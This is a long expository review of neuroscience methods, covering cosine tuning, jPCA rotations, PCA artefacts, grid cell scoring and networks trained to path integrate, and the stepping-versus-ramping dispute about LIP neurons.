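This curve peaks at 1 when θ is zero and falls to 0.018 in the opposite direction. It crosses the halfway value, 0.509, at 48.5 degrees from the peak, where cos θ is 0.66, so its full width at that height is 97 degrees.

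To find out how well a cosine fits, write the curve as a Fourier series:

f(θ) = 0.309 + 0.431 cos θ + 0.186 cos 2θ + 0.058 cos 3θ + 0.014 cos 4θ + …

The standard expansion has constant term e⁻² I₀(2) and coefficients 2e⁻² Iₙ(2) for cos nθ, where the Iₙ are modified Bessel functions. The product of any two different terms averages to zero over a full circle, so the least-squares cosine is the first two terms of the series and the residual is the rest.

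For the same reason, each term after the constant adds to the variance separately, in proportion to the square of its coefficient. The share that the cosine explains is:

0.431² / (0.431² + 0.186² + 0.058² + 0.014²) ≈ 0.83

A cosine also explains 83% of the variance when the curve is sampled at only eight directions, with one at the peak. Georgopoulos and colleagues rated a fit between 80% and 90% as "very good". Changing the 2 in the exponent to a 3 narrows the curve to 79 degrees, but a cosine still explains 72% of the variance, which is "good" on their scale.

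The errors are easy to see in the residual. If the cell fires 40 spikes per second at its peak, the fitted cosine predicts about 30. In the opposite direction it predicts −5, which is impossible. The difference in width also matters for theories of how the brain divides work among neurons. If preferred directions are evenly spread, half the cells in a cosine-tuned population fire above their midpoint during any movement, compared with 27% in a population with the narrower curve.

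In a study published in 2000, Amirikian and Georgopoulos sampled movement directions more finely and found that motor cortical cells typically had tuning curves narrower than a cosine. The population vector could not have revealed this, because when preferred directions are evenly spread, every Fourier term of the tuning curve except the one-cycle term cancels out of the sum. The vector therefore points in the same direction whether the cells have narrow curves or cosine curves.

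### A system that can only rotate

By the 2000s, a more basic problem with fixed tuning curves had become clear. The firing rates of many neurons in the motor cortex rise and fall several times during a single reach, and a cell's preferred direction while the monkey prepares to move barely predicts its preferred direction during the movement. Some researchers responded by asking how the activity of the whole population at one moment leads to its activity at the next, instead of what each neuron represents. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), this idea appeared in the literature as early as 1992, but researchers couldn't test it until they could record from enough neurons.

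Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues did so in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012). They analysed nine data sets from four monkeys, with 469 individually recorded neurons and 364 other recordings from implanted electrode arrays. The monkeys made between 27 and 108 different reaches, some straight and some curved around obstacles. The experimenters averaged each neuron's activity over many repeats of each reach.

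At any moment, the activity of 100 neurons is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space with 100 dimensions. During a reach, the point traces a path. To make the path manageable, Churchland and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. They kept six directions. The population's activity at time t in reach c was then a list of six numbers, x(t, c), and they fitted this equation:

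dx/dt = M x, where M = −Mᵀ

The left side is the rate of change of x. M is a table of 36 numbers, and the condition on the right, skew symmetry, means that flipping the table across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, this leaves a single free number, ω:

dx₁/dt = −ω x₂

dx₂/dt = ω x₁

The solution is a circle, x₁ = r cos(ωt + α) and x₂ = r sin(ωt + α). In six dimensions, the condition leaves 15 free parameters, and the solution is always a combination of rotations in three perpendicular planes, each at its own speed. The procedure, jPCA, then displays the plane with the fastest rotation.

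The system that jPCA fits can only rotate; it can't grow, decay or move in a straight line. jPCA would therefore return a "best" plane of rotation for any data. The evidence for rotations depends on how well they fit, and on how well they fit data where there is reason to expect a poor fit.

Churchland and colleagues found that the rotational M fitted their recordings nearly as well as the best M without the condition. The paths turned in the same direction for all reaches, even opposite ones. The best plane contained 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes together contained 50–70%. Shuffling the data eliminated the rotations. The researchers also simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, and others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population rotated consistently, and the monkeys' recorded muscle activity rotated only weakly.

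In their comparison of fast and slow reaches, the rotations were larger during fast reaches but not faster. The fitted speed was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and 12.2 and 13.5 in another. If the rotations merely mirrored the arm's movement, they should have sped up when the arm did.

They also showed that rotations could be useful for producing movement. The sum of two rotations with fixed frequencies reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence, because they fitted a new size and starting phase for both rotations in every reach, which gave the model four free parameters for each short, smooth curve. A close match therefore shows that the cortex could build muscle commands this way, but not that it does.

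### Rotations from a firing order

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of the published data sets in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*. They sorted its 218 neurons by when their activity peaked, and found that the order was roughly the same in all 108 kinds of reach. They argued that this order is enough to produce rotations. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine and another's a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

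To test this, they simulated 218 neurons with almost none of the properties of the motor cortex. Each neuron fired one bell-shaped burst, one millisecond after the previous neuron's, with a random height in each condition. jPCA returned circles when half of the conditions started 150 milliseconds later than the rest, but not when all the neurons fired at once.

jPCA's result depends on the delay between conditions. When every condition started at the same time, jPCA returned only noise, even though the neurons still fired in order. jPCA normally begins by subtracting each neuron's average over all conditions, which removes any sequence that the conditions share. When two equal groups of conditions start at different times, the subtraction leaves two patterns, each roughly the negative of the other. A path and its negative turn in the same direction, so the output looks like a rotation that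 is consistent across conditions.

Churchland and colleagues subtracted the average to exclude rotations that are the same in every condition and might have a trivial cause. Lebedev and colleagues consider the subtraction arbitrary, and note that the equation describes actual firing rates rather than differences from an average. The simulation proves that jPCA can return neat circles without any mechanism specific to movement. It is less clear how much of the original result this explains, because Churchland and colleagues aligned their recordings to the start of movement, which should leave timing differences much smaller than 150 milliseconds.

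Lebedev and colleagues also used ordinary linear regression to turn the recordings into shapes they had chosen, a circle and a figure-eight. A regression fitted to half of the reaches still produced both shapes from the other half. This test did little to rule out arbitrary shapes because the held-out reaches had almost the same firing order as the ones used for fitting. Still, the regression was fitted to a specified shape and could give every neuron its own weight, while jPCA had only six dimensions and 15 free parameters.

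### Phantom oscillations

PCA, the step before jPCA, can also produce oscillations that are not in the data. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that this happens when the data are smooth or consist of the same signal shifted in time.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* had already worked out the case of shifted signals in 2016. Suppose every neuron has the same response z(t), but neuron i is early by a small time τᵢ and has strength aᵢ. Its activity is then approximately:

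aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

One component would describe all the neurons if their responses weren't shifted. The shifts add a second component shaped like z′, the slope of the response, and larger shifts add another shaped like the slope of the slope. If z is a single hump, z′ has a positive lobe followed by a negative one, and the next component has three alternating lobes. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, although every neuron rises and falls only once. Plotting the hump against its slope also gives a closed loop, with the slope positive while the hump rises, zero at the top and negative as it falls.

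Smooth noise produces waves for a different reason. PCA uses the covariance between every pair of moments, which measures how strongly activity at the two moments varies together. If the covariance depends only on the time between the two moments, and the recording is treated as a loop, the components are exactly sines and cosines. The slowest waves come first because smooth signals vary mostly at low frequencies. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA also gives Fourier-like components for natural images, which are smooth across space. The same caution applies to circles that researchers find with PCA in language models.

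Dyer and Kording also say that jPCA can find rotations that don't exist, citing Lebedev and colleagues. That slightly overstates the earlier result. The simulated population's activity did follow a curved path, because the neurons fired in order, but the simulation had no mechanism like the one Churchland and colleagues had proposed.

Shinn's result doesn't refute the 2012 finding either. If neurons carried independent smooth noise, the population's activity would rotate one way in some reaches and the other way in others, so a single rotational equation would fit badly. But Shinn's result does mean that a wave-like component, or a loop in a plot of two components, is very weak evidence of an oscillation in the brain.

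### Controls and rival tests

The method's own developers had worried about smoothness. Cunningham had helped to design jPCA, and in 2017 he and Elsayed published a way to generate random data sets that keep the simpler features of a recording. These data sets had the same averages as the real data, and the same covariances across times, across neurons and across reaches, but were otherwise as random as possible. When Elsayed and Cunningham ran the same analysis on both, the rotational structure was stronger in the motor cortex data than in the random data.

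This is a much better null model than simple shuffling, which destroys the smoothness and correlations that could produce a false result. It rules out the explanation that any data with these covariances would rotate equally well. However, the surrogates preserve the covariances across neurons and across times separately, so they may not preserve the order in which neurons fire. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a rotating circuit from the consistent firing order that Lebedev and colleagues described.

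Other tests avoid jPCA altogether. Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, treated a recording as a block of numbers with three sides: neurons, reaches and times. If neurons are tuned to a few outside variables, such as the hand's velocity, a few basic neurons are enough to compose all the others. If the population instead follows fixed linear dynamics, its starting state determines its whole path:

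x(t, c) = exp(Mt) · x(0, c)

In that case, a few basic reaches can be combined to produce all the others. M does not have to produce rotations for this argument to hold. Seely and colleagues found that only dynamical models matched the structure of recordings from the motor cortex.

Another test is whether a population's path crosses itself. If current activity alone determines what happens next, the population can't pass through the same state twice and leave in different directions, so its path can be a circle but not a figure-eight. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe a "tangling" index that measures how close a path comes to such a crossing. When monkeys turned a pedal by hand, tangling was much lower in the motor cortex than in the sensory cortex or the muscles. Chung and Abbott take this as support for the idea that the motor cortex generates the movement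 pattern, but tangling could also be low in a region that receives a well-ordered pattern from elsewhere.

Humphries showed in 2020 that innocuous-looking choices in reducing the number of dimensions could make either of two rival views of neural activity appear true. On one view, the reduced dimensions are only a convenient summary for researchers, and on the other they are close to what the brain uses.

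### What produces the rotations

Churchland and colleagues wrote that the circuit responsible for the rotations might lie within the motor cortex or might also include the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. Later work makes it look unlikely that the motor cortex produces the rotations alone.

In 2021, Kalidindi and colleagues trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm using feedback from the limb. The networks' activity rotated even after the researchers removed the connections among units that would let a network generate rotations by itself. The feedback signals also rotated, as did activity recorded from the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Rotations are also weak or absent in the motor cortex when monkeys grasp objects, so they aren't a general feature of how the region controls movement.

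Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev argued in 2024 that rotations and travelling waves of activity are usually the same phenomenon, after finding wave patterns behind the rotations in several data sets. The two sides are closer on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests, since a population that rotates must contain neurons that peak at different times. The population approach has also produced results that don't depend on rotations. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* cites a 2014 study in which Kaufman and colleagues found that activity during preparation and activity during movement lie along perpendicular directions, which could explain how the same neurons can prepare a reach without starting it.

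The most direct evidence about the cause comes from interfering with the system. In 2020, Sauerbrei and colleagues silenced the thalamus, which sends signals to the cortex, while mice were reaching for food. This disrupted motor cortex activity and limb movement at every stage of the reach they tested. In these mice, at least, the motor cortex needed continuing input to produce its normal pattern. Fitting a model to recordings of the motor cortex alone could not have established this.

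## Grid cells in rats and in trained networks since 2005

An animal can track its position by adding up its own movements, which researchers call path integration. Much of the research on this ability concerns the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Some entorhinal cells, called grid cells, respond to the animal's position in a pattern regular enough to see without fitting a formula. But researchers needed a formula to decide which cells counted as grid cells, and that formula later shaped theories of the region and tests of artificial networks.

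### The hexagonal pattern

Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded from rats moving around an enclosure. They found cells that each fired at many separate spots, which formed the corners of equilateral triangles covering the floor, and named them grid cells. In one cell pictured in Redish's commentary *Through the Grid, a Window on Cognition*, the spots were about 50 centimetres apart. Neighbouring cells' grids had the same spacing and orientation, but their spots lay in different places. The pattern lined up with landmarks but persisted without them, so Hafting and colleagues suggested it might belong to a map based on path integration.

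Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells that share one lattice but shift it by different amounts. A rodent has only a handful of modules, according to Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*

Theorists usually idealise a grid cell as a sum of three plane waves, as *Hexagons all the way down* explains. One common version is:

r(x) = (2R/9) · [3/2 + cos(k₁·(x − x₀)) + cos(k₂·(x − x₀)) + cos(k₃·(x − x₀))]

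Each cosine forms parallel stripes across the floor. The arrows k₁, k₂ and k₃ point at right angles to their stripes, in directions 60 degrees apart, and each has length 4π/(√3λ), where λ is the distance between neighbouring spots. The firing rate r reaches its peak, R, where the crests of all three waves meet. If the spots are 50 centimetres apart, the crests of each wave are 43 centimetres apart.

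The formula has five parameters: the peak rate, the spacing, the orientation and the two coordinates of x₀. Whatever values they take, every spot has the same height, the lattice continues forever without bending, and the average rate over the floor is a third of the peak.

### How a score decides what counts

Researchers usually compute a grid score, which measures how well a cell's firing map matches a rotated copy of itself, rather than fitting the three waves to the cell.

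The calculation begins with the map's autocorrelation, the correlation between the map and a copy of itself after every possible shift. For a good grid cell, this gives a central peak surrounded by six others. The analyst cuts out a ring that contains the six peaks but not the centre, rotates it, and correlates it with the original. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* uses a strict version of the score:

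score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

Suppose the correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 at 60 and 120 degrees, and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the other three angles. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.2), or 0.8. A square lattice gets a low score because it matches itself after a 90-degree rotation.

Laboratories calculate the score in different ways. *Recurrent circuits within medial entorhinal cortex superficial layers support grid cell firing* uses the difference between two averages, while *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* uses a ratio. *Purely Translational Realignment in Grid Cell Firing Patterns* subtracts the lowest correlation from the highest, which would give the example above a score of 1.1. Taken literally, that rule would also give a square lattice a high score. *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths* tries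 30 rings of different sizes and keeps the highest score, which raises the scores of irregular cells too.

A threshold then separates grid cells from the rest. Analysts usually set it using shuffled data, made by shifting a cell's spikes along the animal's path by a random interval. This preserves the timing of the spikes relative to one another but breaks their connection to places. Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the shuffled scores, which was 0.57, and 101 of their 794 mouse cells passed. At the 95th percentile, which other studies use, about 40 of 794 cells would pass by chance even if none had a grid.

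### A torus in the population's activity

The hexagonal form also led to a successful prediction about how grid cells behave together. Fuhs and Touretzky (2006) and Burak and Fiete (2009) modeled grid cells as continuous attractor networks, in which the connections between neurons allow only certain patterns of joint activity. Signals about the animal's velocity move the network smoothly from one of these patterns to the next.

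In these models, the permitted patterns of a module form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The firing of every cell in a module repeats on the same lattice, so the cells' joint activity is identical at positions one lattice step apart. The module therefore records only the animal's position within a single rhombus-shaped tile. When the animal crosses one edge of the tile, its recorded position re-enters through the opposite edge. Joining one pair of opposite edges makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus.

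If the firing patterns of a set of cells share one lattice and have enough different shifts, the cells' joint activity will trace a torus as the animal crosses an open floor, whatever produces the lattice. A better test of the attractor models is whether the torus persists when the firing pattern across the floor is distorted or the animal is asleep.

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, ran this test on six modules from three rats. They found the modules by grouping cells with similar autocorrelations, without assuming any particular geometry. After excluding cells that were also tuned to head direction, they used PCA to reduce each module's activity to six components, which explained an especially large share of the variance. Six components are expected from the ideal form because a shifted cosine is a weighted sum of an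 unshifted cosine and sine. Three waves therefore give six patterns, which can be combined to produce the firing pattern of every cell in the module.

To identify the shape, Gardner and colleagues placed a ball around each recorded state and let the balls grow until they merged. Gaps that remain over a wide range of ball sizes are probably real features of the shape. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this combination while the rats explored an open floor, and each feature persisted over a wider range of ball sizes than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

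The torus also persisted on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the cells' lattices were distorted. Each cell kept roughly the same place on the torus, shifting by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells' identities. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. In one of the two modules that lacked it in slow-wave sleep, it appeared when the researchers analysed only the cells that fire in bursts. The module where it never appeared during sleep had only 72 cells.

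These results are strong evidence that the cells' coordination comes from within the brain rather than from the room, as the attractor models predicted. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports a torus in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. The mechanism is less certain. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus appear. Artificial networks trained on modular addition can also produce tori, so the shape alone doesn't identify what a system computes.

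### Where the lattice bends or disappears

Real grids are often less regular than the formula. Dorrell and Whittington describe lattices that bend along the walls of trapezoidal enclosures, become finer near boundaries and warp in response to rewards. Carpenter, Manson and colleagues note in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments* (2015) that boundaries can also break a grid into fragments, although some irregularities disappear as the animal gains experience.

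Such distortions lower the grid score even when a cell's firing remains perfectly periodic. If a lattice is 20% longer along one of its axes, the neighbouring peaks at 60 and 120 degrees move to about 55 and 125. A 60-degree rotation then misses some peaks by about 5 degrees and others by 9. A threshold on the score can therefore reject a cell because its lattice is stretched, so Gardner and colleagues looked for modules without assuming a geometry. Because the torus persisted despite distortion, they suggest that the irregularities arise in the mapping between the room and the torus rather than in the torus itself.

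The formula also gives every spot the same height, but differences in height can carry information. Diehl, Hon and colleagues (2017), in *Grid and Nongrid Cells in Medial Entorhinal Cortex Represent Spatial Location*, recorded from rats in a box whose walls could be black or white. Changing the colour barely moved the spots, but it changed which spots were strongest. The correlation between the spots' firing rates in two sessions was 0.43 when the colour stayed the same. When the colour changed, the correlation was 0.13, no better than chance.

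In three dimensions, most theories predicted that a grid cell's firing spots would form a densely packed lattice, like oranges in a crate. Dorrell and Whittington report that recordings published in 2021 by Ginosar and colleagues and by Grieves and colleagues instead showed spots that appear randomly scattered, with no lattice extending through the whole space. The hexagonal pattern may be specific to animals moving on a surface.

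### Spatial cells below the threshold

Most cells in the medial entorhinal cortex are not grid cells. Some belong to other named types, such as border cells, which fire near walls, and head direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way. Researchers identify these types with scores and thresholds too, and many cells meet none of the thresholds.

Hardcastle and colleagues examined these neglected cells with a model that had no preset tuning shapes:

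rate = exp(P[position] + H[head direction] + S[speed] + T[theta phase])

Hardcastle and colleagues used a model that divides the floor into 400 squares and learns a separate weight for each, so the position map can take any shape at that resolution. It also learns a separate weight for each of 18 head directions, 10 speeds and 18 phases of theta, a rhythm in the region's activity. They added a variable to a cell's model only if it significantly improved predictions on held-out data.

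The model detected 617 of the 794 cells, and 561 of these encoded position, head direction or speed. The score thresholds had found only 332. Of the 421 cells that encoded position, 307 were neither grid cells nor border cells, and many of these had just one or two irregular firing spots. The model missed 49 cells that passed a score threshold, and these tended to have less stable tuning.

The larger total is convincing because it rests on predicting new data, but the model assumes that speed and head direction can only make the whole position map stronger or weaker, not change its shape. This follows from the exponential, which turns the sum into a product. *Gaussian Process Inference Reveals Non-separability of Position and Velocity Tuning* later found that grid cells' tuning to position and velocity doesn't separate in this way.

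Diehl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by using shuffled data differently. Earlier studies had often pooled the shuffled data from all cells to set one threshold, even though measures of spatial tuning depend on a cell's firing rate. Diehl and colleagues compared each cell with its own shuffles and required its map to be both informative and similar in the two halves of a session. By these criteria, about 95% of 345 cells counted as spatial. Grid cells made up 17.7% of all 345 cells, border cells 9.3%, and spatial cells of neither type 67.5%.

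These non-grid cells had reliable maps, with a median correlation of 0.62 between a cell's maps from two sessions in the same box. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the box changed shape and 0.26 when it changed colour, even though the grid cells' spots hardly moved. The non-grid cells therefore carry information about the surroundings that is not found in the positions of the grid cells' spots, and an analysis restricted to cells with high grid scores would miss it.

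Hardcastle and colleagues argued that this variety is a problem for attractor models, which generally need every neuron to have the same tuning shape. The torus doesn't remove the problem, because most of the region's cells were not part of that test. Grid cells made up only 8–26% of the cells Gardner and colleagues recorded.

The choice of experiments may also have hidden what grid cells represent. Huber proposes in *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* that each grid cell represents a non-spatial property, such as a sound, and appears spatial because the property is present everywhere in a plain enclosure. This is a minority view, but experiments that vary only the animal's position can't test it.

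### Grid units in trained networks

In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks could develop grid cells by learning to path integrate. Cueva and Wei trained a recurrent network, in which units feed their activity back to one another at each time step, to output a simulated animal's coordinates from its velocity. Some units developed grids, but these were often square. Banino and colleagues trained a larger system to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire at one or a few places. Some of its units had firing patterns that looked hexagonal.

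Sorscher and colleagues then argued that the hexagons in Banino's network were indistinguishable from low-pass filtered noise. Smoothing random numbers produces blobs of similar size, and a small arena has room for only a few. Since the grid score is based on one ring around the centre, some of these random maps will look hexagonal by chance. Filtered noise is therefore a useful null model for any claim about grid units.

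In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues obtained clearer hexagons by changing the targets and preventing the units from having negative activity. Each simulated place cell was now a difference of two bell curves, with a peak surrounded by a region of inhibition. Their theory explains why this works. The best internal units for reproducing a set of targets are the main components of the correlations between positions:

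Σ(x, x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x′)

Here pᵢ(x) is the target activity of place cell i at position x. If the targets cover the floor evenly, these components are waves, for the same reason that PCA finds waves in smooth recordings. The strongest wave is the one with the most power in the target's own shape. A single bell curve has most power at frequency zero, so it favours no pattern at all. For a difference of two bell curves with equal total weight, the strength of frequency k is proportional to:

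exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

σ_E is the width of the peak and σ_I the width of the surround. This expression is zero when k is zero. If the surround is twice as wide as the peak, it is largest at k = 0.96/σ_E, which corresponds to a grid spacing of about 7.5σ_E. A peak 12 centimetres wide would thus produce spots about 91 centimetres apart.

Waves of this frequency are equally strong in every direction. The requirement that activity not be negative favours sets of three waves whose arrows add up to zero, and three arrows of equal length do this only when they are 120 degrees apart. Reversing an arrow doesn't change the wave's stripes, so these are the three plane waves of the ideal grid cell. In this derivation, the hexagon comes from the targets and the requirement that activity not be negative, without any use of path integration.

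### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how often networks that learn path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, targets and other settings but concentrating on settings that had produced grids before. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

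Most of the networks learned to navigate, but few developed grid patterns. None of those trained to output coordinates or single bell curves did. The grid patterns depended on training targets with an inhibitory surround, which real place cells don't have.

The details of the surround also mattered. The papers by Sorscher and colleagues described two bell curves of equal height, but their code used curves of equal total weight. With a surround twice as wide as the peak, equal heights would give the surround four times the weight, so the strongest component would be flat. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the targets as described, they found no grids. They then searched the range of heights in which the theory allows lattices. Only one of 1,086 runs scored better than the equal-weight networks, and two more runs with its settings but different random starting values scored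 poorly.

The networks also failed to develop grids when the simulated place cells used as targets were more realistic, with several firing spots and a range of sizes, yet they navigated just as accurately. Even the networks that did develop grids usually had only one module, with a spacing set by the target width the programmer had chosen.

These results contradict the claim that training a network to path integrate is enough to produce grid cells. In a poster on the work, Schaeffer and colleagues quote Banino and colleagues as saying that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". The results do not show that the brain lacks the conditions that produce grids.

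In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) used networks of this kind to model the many irregular cells in medial entorhinal cortex. The networks predicted the activity of mouse neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did, which seemed to count in the networks' favour. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks did well partly because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a regression more signals to combine when fitting the neurons. Networks with more varied activity did predict the neurons better, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation is not yet strong evidence.

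### The reply and the 2026 review

Sorscher and colleagues replied in 2022, disputing how sensitive the grids were to such details. Schaeffer and colleagues reran the networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024 and argued that the exchange supported their case. All the networks on both sides had learned to path integrate, but whether they developed grids depended on how the researchers set them up. Two more rebuttals from Schaeffer's side followed.

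In their January 2026 review of the field, Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for careful tuning a fatal problem, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the inhibitory surround more serious, because single bell curves fit real place cells better and many realistic targets produce no grids.

They nevertheless conclude that path integration is essential to explaining grid cells. Without it, the theory based on targets produces two groups of hexagons rotated 30 degrees from each other, a pattern nobody has observed in animals. Training the network to path integrate aligns the two groups. To produce several modules, the training objective must also stop rewarding the network for separating positions it can already tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce several modules without having them built in. One is their own, which gives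 them a stake in this conclusion, and the other is by Schaeffer and colleagues.

Overall, they explain grid cells as an accurate code for position that supports path integration within biological limits, such as firing rates that must be low and can't be negative. No single model yet reproduces everything they set out to explain, including grid cells that are also tuned to head direction.

In standard recurrent networks, path integration may not depend on the grid units. Schøyen and colleagues and Pettersen and colleagues found that the networks can path integrate without them, and that units with striped firing maps seem to do it instead. Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that the networks split the problem into two one-dimensional problems, with a separate group of striped units tracking movement along each direction. Evidence from mice, however, suggests that grid cells do contribute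 to path integration in animals. When Gil and colleagues removed a type of receptor from the brain region that contains grid cells, the grid cells lost their pattern while other spatial cells kept theirs, and the mice became worse at path integration.

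## Held-out prediction and model comparison in neuroscience since 2015

Held-out prediction and model comparison are neuroscientists' two main safeguards against imposing a formula on their data, and both catch many errors. But a long dispute about how monkeys make decisions showed how easily a comparison can favour a model for the wrong reason. Later work on simulated circuits showed that a model can predict new data well and still contain the wrong mechanism.

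### Ramps and steps in the parietal cortex

In a standard decision-making experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements, gradually fire faster before the monkey chooses one target and slower before it chooses the other. These ramps appear when experimenters average over many trials. Researchers generally took them as a sign that the neurons add up evidence until it reaches a threshold.

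A neuron's average firing rate across trials can ramp even if its rate doesn't ramp on any single trial. Suppose the rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second on each trial, at a time equally likely to be anywhere from 200 to 700 milliseconds into the trial. The average rises in a straight line between those times and passes 30 at 450 milliseconds, although the neuron never fires at 30 spikes per second.

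Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, therefore compared two models of single trials. In the ramping model, the rate follows a random walk with a steady drift:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + μΔt + σ√Δt · ε

Here x is the underlying rate, μ is a drift that depends on the strength and direction of the motion, σ sets the size of the noise, and ε is a new random number at each step. The rate stays fixed once it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at one level and jumps once, at a random time, to a higher or lower level. Both models produce spikes at random at the current rate.

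Latimer and colleagues fitted the stepping and ramping models to 40 neurons whose average firing rates ramped and depended strongly on the monkey's choice. They scored the fits with the deviance information criterion, which averages a model's misfit over the plausible values of its parameters and adds a penalty for flexibility. Stepping scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. A gap of more than 10 points usually counts as strong support, and stepping led by that much in 25 neurons and ramping in 6.

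Stepping explained 94% of the variance in the average firing rates and ramping explained 78%, so the averages alone could hardly have separated the models. The models differed more on the variability between trials, where stepping explained 40% of the pattern and ramping did worse than a flat line. The inferred steps also predicted the monkey's choices better than spike counts did, even though the choices were not used to fit the models.

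### A ramping model that could not level off

Shadlen, Kiani and eight colleagues (2016), including several who had developed the evidence-accumulation account, replied in a comment in the same journal. They pointed to other experiments that a single step in firing rate explains poorly. In one, a sequence of shapes supplied the evidence piece by piece, and LIP neurons changed their firing rates by a graded amount after each shape.

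Shadlen and colleagues also argued that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could jump at any time, while the ramping model had to start accumulating at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used the evidence for 70 to 310 milliseconds in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If the monkey began using the evidence at a different moment in each trial, its neurons would produce short ramps at random times, which the stepping model could fit better than the ramping model.

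Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found that the ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one, so a falling firing rate kept falling until it was close to zero. But real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second when the evidence favours the other target.

To estimate how much this mismatch worsens the fit, suppose the model predicts a rate of 0.1 spikes per second late in a trial, and the neuron fires at 10. Each late spike is then 100 times less probable under the model than it should be, which adds 2 ln 100, or about 9 points, to the misfit. The silence between one spike and the next subtracts about 2 points, so two late spikes add about 14 points overall, more than the gap that counts as strong support. The fitting procedure can reduce this misfit only by distorting something else, such as making the downward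 slope too shallow.

Latimer and colleagues' method had passed a model recovery check. Zylberberg and Shadlen repeated the check with the same code, and when they simulated ramping neurons, the comparison correctly chose ramping in all but one data set. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates, it strongly favoured stepping, although every neuron still ramped. The original check missed this problem because its simulated ramping data came from the ramping model, which can't generate the late spikes that count against it. Model recovery shows that a method can tell two models apart on data generated by those models, but real neurons may follow neither.

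The recorded neurons fitted this diagnosis. Nine of the 40 fired below 2 spikes per second in their low state, so they had few late spikes to count against ramping. Ramping was the better model for five of these nine, but for only four of the other 31. In a separate set of 16 neurons, from an experiment in which the monkey could answer at any time, removing some of the background spikes raised the number better described by ramping from four to eight.

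### What changed the tally

In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this kind of reversal was a more general risk. They simulated neurons that followed the concept of one theory of decision-making but departed slightly from its mathematical version. In different simulations, the spikes had a slightly different statistical distribution, the neurons carried a second signal, or their parameters drifted over time. Any of these departures could make the comparison favor the other theory. Features of recordings from macaque cortex suggested that real results could be affected too.

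One response is to improve both models. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) first gave both models more realistic spiking statistics, and the stepping model still described more neurons better than the ramping model did. They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and an output curve that flattens at high rates. With these changes, each model was the better description for about the same number of neurons.

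For many neurons, the fitted ramping model had a large random component, so its rate could change abruptly, much as a step does. The result therefore doesn't mean that half the neurons ramp smoothly. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that stepping and ramping may be less distinct than their names suggest. A comparison ranks only the models that researchers include, and here a small change to one model changed the result.

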